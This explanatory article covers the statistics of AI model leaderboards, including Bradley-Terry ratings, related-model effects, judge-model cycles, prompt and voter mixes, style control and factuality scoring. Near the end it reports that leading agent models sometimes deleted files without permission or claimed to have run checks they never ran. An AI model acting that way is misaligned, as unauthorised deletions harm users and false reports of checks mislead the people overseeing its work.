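Under an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The axiom implies the Bradley-Terry formula for choices between two options. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers changed the recordings to buses. Suppose a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus joins them, the axiom gives each option a third of the trips. But the car would probably keep half, and the buses would split the rest.

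The same problem affects direct comparisons. If the blue bus is a penny cheaper, nearly everyone choosing between the two buses will take the blue one, but the penny will hardly change anyone's choice between a bus and a car. No single score per option can reproduce both results. Likewise, a new version of a language model may give the same answers as the old one with a few errors corrected. Voters comparing the two versions can easily prefer the new one, but the corrections make little difference when voters compare either version with a model that has a very different style.

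One can express this as correlated noise. Give each model a score plus a random error that varies from battle to battle, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between the errors of models *i* and *j*. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1 - \rho_{ij})}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Two similar models tend to have the same good and bad luck, so most of the noise cancels and a small difference in score decides more battles. Ameli and colleagues had already added such correlations to the Bradley-Terry model, but without connecting them to families of models.

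Bakshi and colleagues call the resulting steepness decisiveness and add it to the formula as a multiplier:

$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ beating } j = k_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. A separate multiplier for every pair could match any win rate between two models with different scores, so there would be nothing to test. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used one multiplier for each kind of relation, and labeled the pairs from public names and documentation before looking at any votes.

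### The multipliers

Their main data came from a log of 1.8 million Arena votes up to August 2024. They dropped ties and kept model pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The table also gives results from a smaller set of votes cast in 2025 on newer models.

| Relation | Example | Pairs in 2024 | Multiplier, 2024 (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
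| Versions of one model | GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

Unrelated models have a multiplier of 1 by definition. In the 2024 votes, the effect is larger for more closely related models, as the theory predicts. The 2025 votes suggest the same pattern. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.008 after a correction for overdispersion), but there are too few votes to show that each one differs from 1 on its own.

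Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 battles with a winner, which corresponds to a gap of 105 rating points. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a gap of 73 points.

Bakshi and colleagues repeated this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents and fitted a line through the results. If the formula is right, the slope should be 1, because a pair's direct log-odds should on average equal the log-odds implied by their shared opponents. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.10 for models from the same company, 1.23 for different sizes of a model and 1.28 for different versions. Because the direct and indirect results come from separate votes, this is strong evidence that the formula works well on average for unrelated models and understates the differences between related ones.

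### Ties, prompts and timing

Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. How ties are counted therefore changes the multipliers more than most other choices do.

| Check on the 2024 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped (main result) | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
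| Ties as a separate outcome (Davidson's model) | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| A separate score for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Counting ties as half-wins hides part of the effect, because related models tie more often and the extra ties pull their scores toward 50%. A model that wins two thirds of the votes that aren't ties has an average score of 60.8% if 35% of all votes are ties, but 59.3% if 44% are. The smaller multipliers in the second row apply to leaderboards that count ties this way.

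Timing might have produced a false effect, because Arena samples new models heavily and often pairs them with their predecessors. But the multipliers hardly changed when each model got a separate score for every week. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

Similar answers may explain the effect better than family labels do. In the 2025 votes, decisiveness rose by 12% with each standard deviation of similarity in two models' wording, and family labels added almost nothing once wording was accounted for. In the 2024 votes, similarity in formatting was the best predictor, and the labels still added information. Similarity in meaning mattered less in both sets. These are only correlations, and related models also share training data and many other traits.

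### A stable order with odds too close to even

The multipliers barely change the leaderboard. The 2024 ratings computed with them had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with those computed without them. Ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the ratings.

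Using votes they had kept out of the fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. A prediction of 60% should therefore be about 61%, and 70% should be nearly 72%. The 9% is an average over all related pairs, most of which are different generations from one company, where the effect is weakest. The error can be larger for two versions of one model. For example, plain ratings gave Yi-Large-Preview a 55% chance of beating Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 battles that had a winner.

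Adding the multipliers reduced the 9% error to about 4% but made little difference to overall prediction. A correction with six extra parameters, three for decisiveness and three for ties, lowered the average loss on random held-out votes by 0.00096, and the tie parameters alone accounted for 0.00091 of that.

The correction also transferred poorly to new models. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers from the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 votes. They computed the 2025 ratings only from battles between unrelated models, then predicted the battles between related models. With the multipliers, the average loss for predicting the winner fell by 0.00014, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.00292 to a fall of 0.00168. The multipliers seemed to overcorrect, making the predicted odds too lopsided instead of too even.

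The effect may still exist in new models. Relatives differ by about half a unit of log-odds on average, and at that distance, correcting a 10% error improves the loss by only about 0.0003 per vote, a gain the transfer test was too imprecise to detect. The best single multiplier for relatives in the 2025 votes was 1.11, but its interval included 1 when Bakshi and colleagues resampled whole companies. A plain rating gap between two new relatives is therefore probably too small, but measuring exactly how much too small would require direct votes.

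### Three answers at once

Arena shows voters only two answers at a time, so its votes can't show how adding a near-copy of one answer as a third option would affect their choices. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges made 138,400 choices, each time picking the best of two or three anonymous answers.

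The main comparison involved a model, its sibling and an outsider. In some menus, an unrelated model of about the same strength replaced the sibling. If Luce's axiom holds, this swap shouldn't change the odds of choosing the outsider over the first model. But the sibling's presence raised the log-odds by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), because the sibling took votes mostly from the first model, its near-copy. An effect of this size would raise the outsider's share of the votes split between it and the first model from 50% to 52.5%.

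This average pools different prompts, and pooling alone can produce such a shift. Suppose the axiom holds on every prompt, both siblings are three times as strong as the outsider on half the prompts and a third as strong on the other half, and the unrelated model is always as strong as the outsider. The pooled log-odds then shift by 0.33. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within prompts, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

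The wins the judges awarded also followed this pattern, since models from the same family tended to do well and badly on the same prompts. Near-copies may therefore look different partly because voters compare them on fewer details, and partly because a leaderboard averages over prompts on which the whole family does well or badly.

Human data are less clear. In a separate dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together. Their ratings of two versions of the same model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, as the theory of correlated noise predicts. But the shift in choices was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

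### Cycles among judge models

A judge model can produce a cycle even on a single prompt with three fixed answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, the judges produced cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, far below the 25% that random verdicts would give. Yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and on fluency the share reached two thirds for one judge.

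These figures are compatible because eight summaries form 56 triples, and one strange verdict can affect several of them. If a judge prefers the worst of eight summaries to the best but is otherwise consistent, that verdict creates six cycles. The least consistent judge, Mistral Small 3.1, produced 17 cycles on its worst article, slightly more than random verdicts would produce on average.

Removing the cycles didn't improve the rankings. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to make each ranking consistent and compared the results with human ratings of coherence. Compared with a Bradley-Terry fit, the repaired ranking got one more of the 28 pairs right with one judge, one fewer with another, and the same number with the other two. Reversing verdicts to make them consistent may not correct the mistaken ones.

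Cycle rates vary widely between judges and tasks. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that cycles are more common with weaker judges and with answers of similar quality. A judge's rate therefore depends on which answers it compares, so comparing rates from different datasets isn't a fair way to rank judges.

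*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 44% of triples formed cycles when eight small judge models compared six chatbot replies in pairs to decide which was more engaging. With one verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples (40%) can form cycles. The 44% probably includes contradictory verdicts from showing the same two replies in both orders, so it reflects position bias as well as intransitivity.

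Their remedy resembles the decisiveness multiplier, but it applies to judges instead of pairs. Each judge *k* gets a number $\sigma_k$, and the log-odds that it prefers *i* to *j* become $(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k$. The method estimates the scores and the $\sigma_k$ together, without human labels, and gives less weight to judges with a large $\sigma_k$. On news summaries, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. The judges that received more weight also produced fewer cycles and agreed better with people.

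However, a consistent judge can still be biased. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that most of the judges share.

Cycles are a bigger problem on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where the ranking depends on the choice of anchor. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead compared all models with one another and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. When both methods corrected for answer length, the new ranking's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking was 1.4% higher than AlpacaEval's, and its Kendall correlation was 4.2% higher.

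### Comparing direct and implied win rates

The most useful check of a Bradley-Terry rating is to compare how often one model actually beat another with what their other battles imply:

1. Choose a pair with many direct battles, leave those battles out and refit the ratings.
2. Calculate the pair's implied win rate *p* from the new ratings.
3. Subtract it from the actual win rate in the *n* direct battles. If the implied rate is precise, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.
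4. Repeat this for all pairs with enough votes, and look for patterns among groups chosen in advance, such as versions of one model.

Leaving out the direct battles matters most on a small leaderboard. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%. The first two pairs imply that A beats C 69.2% of the time, which is 14 points above the true rate. A fit to all three pairs predicts 60%, which is only 5 points above it.

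For the two Llama 3 models, the difference of 4.4 percentage points is about eight standard errors. A difference of two standard errors would be much less convincing, since about 130 of 2,650 pairs would show one that large by chance. Errors too small to establish for one pair can still form a clear pattern across a group of fifty.

Direct battles are better than a correction for choosing between two particular models. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Bakshi and colleagues used the multipliers from the 2024 votes and gave votes to a new model when an older version or another size of it was already on the leaderboard. The table gives the typical error in the estimated win rate between the two models, in percentage points.

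| Votes with a winner | Only against other models, plain formula | Only against other models, multiplier known | Direct battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The plain formula improves little after 1,000 votes because most of its remaining error is bias. Knowing the multiplier would remove that bias, but the transfer test gives little reason to trust a multiplier estimated from older models. Direct battles need no multiplier and have the smallest error at every number of votes.

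## Prompts, voters and writing style behind an average score

A rating is an average over the prompts people entered and the people who voted. A different mix of either can put the same models in a different order.

### Two models, two orders

Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If the two kinds are equally common, A wins 55% of all battles and leads by 35 points. If only a quarter of the prompts are about coding, A wins

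$$0.25 \times 70\% + 0.75 \times 40\% = 47.5\%$$

and trails by 17 points, although neither model has changed. The order flips when coding falls below a third of the prompts.

More votes make both averages more precise, but they don't determine which mix to use. The relevant figure for a programmer is A's 147-point lead on coding, and for a novelist it is A's 70-point deficit on writing.

On Arena, the mix of prompts depends on what visitors ask and on how Arena collects votes. Arena says, for example, that the battles it inserts into ordinary chats lean toward coding and instruction following. Rare kinds of prompt barely affect the overall rating. Arena's Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and need the deepest reasoning. If a model beats a rival on 60% of those prompts and 49% of the rest, its overall win rate is 49.6%, so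 experts who followed the main leaderboard would choose the model that does worse on their kind of prompt.

A mix of prompts can also break the Bradley-Terry formula. In the next table, the formula holds exactly for coding and exactly for writing.

| | Coding | Writing | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B beats C | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A beats C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the mix, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates imply that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. A fit to all three pairs would predict 72.5% for A over B, 72.5% for B over C and 87.5% for A over C, which is wrong for every pair.

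*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) deals with this by estimating ratings that depend on the prompt. To build a leaderboard for a user, it averages the predicted win rates over that user's past prompts and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the averages. If the prompt-level ratings are right, this leaderboard matches the one that unlimited votes on those prompts would give. The leaderboard still gives each model a single score, so it would repeat the errors in the example above.

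### Ratings for one kind of prompt

The simplest way to get a coding rating is to fit only the coding votes. This makes ratings less precise for rare categories. A category with 5.5% of the votes has standard errors about 4.3 times as large as the full leaderboard's.

A single fit can instead use all the votes and let strengths vary with the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, give model *i* the strength

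$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^\top \beta_i,$$

where $x$ lists the features of a prompt, with a 1 for each tag it has, such as "code" or "math". The numbers in $\beta_i$ show how much each tag raises or lowers the model's strength. A prompt with several tags helps to estimate the effects of all of them.

They applied this to ten models and ten tags in a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, leaving out ties. The table gives the estimated rank of four of the models on single-tag prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

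| Model | Code | Creative writing | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 4 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–6) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 6 (1–10) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Mistral Small | 7 (4–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–7) | 7 (1–9) | 6 (2–10) |

Most of these ranks are very uncertain. On problem-solving prompts, eight of the ten models could be first. Mistral Small ranks second for creativity and last for creative writing, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference in ability. The two tags presumably often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the fit.

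Realistic combinations of tags give clearer results. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts, which have six tags, and first on creative prompts with four tags. In both cases its interval contained no other rank. Qwen-Max ranked second for coding (interval 1–3) and ninth for creative (4–10). Its low rank on the creative prompts seems to come mostly from the specificity tag, since it placed fourth and sixth on the two creative tags, though Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude that it is poor at creative tasks.

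One analysis let model strengths vary with prompt length, using five older models and about 55,000 votes. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7B last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could hold any of the five ranks. The fit assumes that strength changes linearly with length, and the estimated slopes were too imprecise to tell any two models apart, so this result doesn't show that the models are equally good at long prompts.

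Another approach is to share information between similar tasks. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, assume that a few underlying abilities explain a model's strength on every task:

$$\theta_{t,m} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_{t,k}\, b_{m,k}.$$

Here $b_{m,k}$ is model *m*'s level of ability *k*, and $a_{t,k}$ is how much task *t* draws on that ability. With 10 tasks, 30 models and three abilities, there are 108 free parameters, compared with 290 for ten separate Bradley-Terry fits. Because the tasks share abilities, votes on math prompts can improve the estimates for coding.

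The method was tested on 81,150 Arena votes by fitting random subsets and checking how well each fit recovered the top five models in each category. An error of 0 means every fit recovered the correct five.

| Votes used | Error with shared abilities | Error with separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 0.577 | 0.654 |
| 8,115 | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| 16,230 | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| 40,575 | 0.221 | 0.198 |

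Sharing helps when votes are scarce, but its advantage disappears once half the data is used. The comparison at that point favors separate fits, because Li and colleagues treated the top five from separate fits to all the votes as correct, and those votes include the half being tested.

Even with all 81,150 votes, the ranks remained uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top three in every category, but its rank intervals, calculated for all ten categories at once, averaged 6.7 places wide with shared abilities and 9.1 with separate fits. The shared-ability method could confirm that Gemini was in the top ten in about 87% of cases, compared with 61% for separate fits. Determining whether it is first or third at math would take many more votes.

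### Voters who want different things

If 60% of voters always prefer model A to model B and the other 40% always prefer B, A leads by 70 points. A would have the same lead if every voter preferred it on 60% of prompts. A is a reasonable choice for anyone in the second case, but in the first it is the wrong choice for 40% of voters.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) extends this to six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same ratings and ranks the models from *a* to *f*.

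Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the second population, everyone finds their favorite, because it is always *a*, *b* or *c*. In the first, 40% of people try only the three models they like least.

A criterion called local stability detects this problem. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/*k* of voters prefer it to all *k* models on the list. In the first population, 40% of voters prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*. That is more than a third, so the top three are not locally stable. Moving *f* up to second place would put each group's favorite in the top three.

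Haghtalab and colleagues propose building the list in rounds, each choosing models for the voters whom earlier choices served badly. They prove that, with high probability, at most about 16/*k* of voters prefer any one omitted model to the whole list of *k* models. For a ranking that must meet the criterion at every length, the best guarantee is about 64/*k*. These bounds are weak. Because a share of voters can't exceed 100%, the first rules out nothing for lists of up to 16 models, and the second rules out nothing for lists of up to 64.

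The method did much better in simulations based on Arena votes. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories supplied a typical ranking of 20 models, and simulated voters deviated at random from their category's ranking. When the deviations were small, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were both unstable, while the new rankings were stable at every length. But these groups differ in what they ask for, and one person may ask for both code and poems, so the simulations provide little evidence of how much people disagree over the same answers.

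Arena would also have to collect votes differently, because the method chooses each person's next comparison based on earlier votes. Longer lists require more votes per person, and Arena's early users averaged fewer than three.

Disagreements between voters can also cancel out. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the verdicts of experts and crowd workers. In one dataset, the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers picked opposite winners in one in eleven comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six models identically. Such reversals don't change the average if they help each model about as often as they hurt it, but they still matter to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to train a model.

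Six models are too few to show that the choice of voters is harmless. They form only 15 pairs, and the 95% interval for the correlation between the two rankings extended down to 0.867, which is the correlation when the rankings disagree on one pair. Arena's text leaderboard has hundreds of models, many only a few points apart, so a small difference between groups of voters could reorder many of them.

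Differences between voters may also help explain why votes between related models are unusually one-sided. Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena's data can't distinguish this explanation from one based on the similarity of the answers.

### Length and formatting in the regression

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has neat headings and bullet points. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction for this in 2024, called style control. It adds four columns to the regression, for the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

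$$\text{log-odds of } A \text{ beating } B = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s.$$

Each $z_s$ is a normalized version of

$$\frac{f_{A,s} - f_{B,s}}{f_{A,s} + f_{B,s}},$$

where $f_{A,s}$ is the amount of feature *s* in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens count as 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only as 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

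Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above the 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the normalization divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains 43 points, which raises its chance of winning an even battle from 50% to 56%. The same increase in a formatting feature adds only 3 to 5 points.

The table shows how the correction changed some ranks in 2024. Several models could share a rank.

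| Model | Overall, plain | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled | Hard prompts, plain to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 to 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 to 7 |

The first four models tied for sixth place before the correction and were up to 14 places apart afterward. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change.

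Style control later became a default. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to ordinary Bradley-Terry because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards used style control by default. Arena still mentions it in its FAQ, so the current text ratings probably include it. If so, a rating gap predicts the win rate between answers of equal length and formatting. The actual win rate can differ if one model usually writes longer answers.

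### Does the correction separate style from substance?

It does so only if nothing unmeasured affects both the style of an answer and the vote. Useful content is an obvious candidate, since a worked explanation makes an answer longer and people may prefer the answer because it explains more. The regression includes length but no measure of usefulness, so the length coefficient combines the effects of both.

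Suppose A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. The fit attributes 43 points of A's advantage to length and subtracts them from its rating. If half of the length effect comes from better explanations, the correct deduction is about 22 points, and A's rating ends up about 22 points too low. A concise model may be rated too high, because the adjustment also adds points for explanations it didn't include.

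The correction can also miss part of a model's style. A friendly tone isn't among the four features, so any votes a model gains from it still count toward the model's rating as if they were for substance.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and hoped to run randomized trials. For example, a trial could randomly assign voters to see the same content with or without headings. Any difference in votes would then come from the headings. Length is harder to randomize because an answer usually can't be made much longer without adding or diluting content.

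There is also a case for not adjusting ratings for style. When Arena introduced its factuality ranking in July 2026, it argued that rewarding formatting and good prose isn't a mistake, because they help people understand an answer. But it worried that a polished answer can hide errors. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may want the unadjusted rating, since the chatbot's users will see its style too.

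### Correctness, safety and absolute quality

A vote records which answer someone preferred, and both answers may be wrong. Suppose a voter picks the correct answer whenever exactly one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. If A answers correctly with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}.$$

Suppose voters pick the correct answer when only one of two models is right, and otherwise choose each model half the time. Model A then wins 55% of the time if it is right on 95% of questions and model B on 85%, but also if A is right on 15% and B on 5%. A leads by 35 rating points in both cases, so a test with known answers is needed to find out whether A is good enough to use.

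Real voters also miss errors, because checking every claim takes too long. For its factuality ranking, Arena extracts the claims from a random sample of battles and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. It compares the average probability for the two answers and converts the difference into a graded win or loss. One set of ratings then has to fit both kinds of result by minimizing

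$$(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{votes}} + w\,\ell_{\text{facts}},$$

plus a small ridge penalty. The default weight $w$ is 25%.

In the text battles, the average answer made five claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. As the weight on factuality increased, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while those of Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

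A model that does poorly on factuality can still lead this ranking when factuality has a 25% weight, although Arena's post says that models that aren't factual will be essentially unable to top it. For example, if there are only two models and each loss is averaged over its own battles, a model that gets 65% of the human votes and 30% of the factuality results leads with a combined score of 56%. Arena's claim is more plausible near the top of the leaderboard, where the human votes are almost evenly split.

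An answer that makes no checkable claims can't lose on factuality. If only the other answer makes such claims, the two tie when the claims are true overall, and the other answer loses when they are false. Only the human votes penalize an answer that is unhelpful because it makes no claims. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the factuality ranking was optional at launch, and readers had to select it under "Corrections".

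Votes are a poor measure of safety too. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may vote for the model that provides them. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with tools, the user may never notice a harmful step.

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index based on agents' behavior. It measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (Arena's *Product Changelog*, 2026). Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that alignment improved across generations. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

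If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would then appear about three times per model, which is too few to compare the models' failure rates reliably.

Such measures also depend on their definitions. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's steerability score for agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The revised score covers every turn that Arena can judge.

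Arena's AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, rank models using reward models trained on past Arena votes to predict human preferences. They may give results sooner, but they can't be expected to catch errors that voters overlooked.

### Comparing separate leaderboards

On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) with 1,487 points, while Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527. The 40-point difference is meaningless, because each list has its own zero point.

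The gaps may not be comparable either. The Coding Index combines signals from agent sessions, such as task completion and users' praise or complaints, so its gaps don't necessarily convert to win rates in the usual way. Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of the next model on this index. On a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, a gap that size would mean winning 65% of battles against that model. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 8 points ahead of Fable.

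Two Bradley-Terry leaderboards do allow one useful comparison if the same two models appear on both. In the first example, A leads B by 147 points on coding and trails by 70 on writing. This 217-point swing doesn't depend on either list's zero point, and it shows that A does better against B on coding than on writing. It can't show whether A is unusually good at coding or B is unusually bad at it, and a third model would only add another relative comparison.
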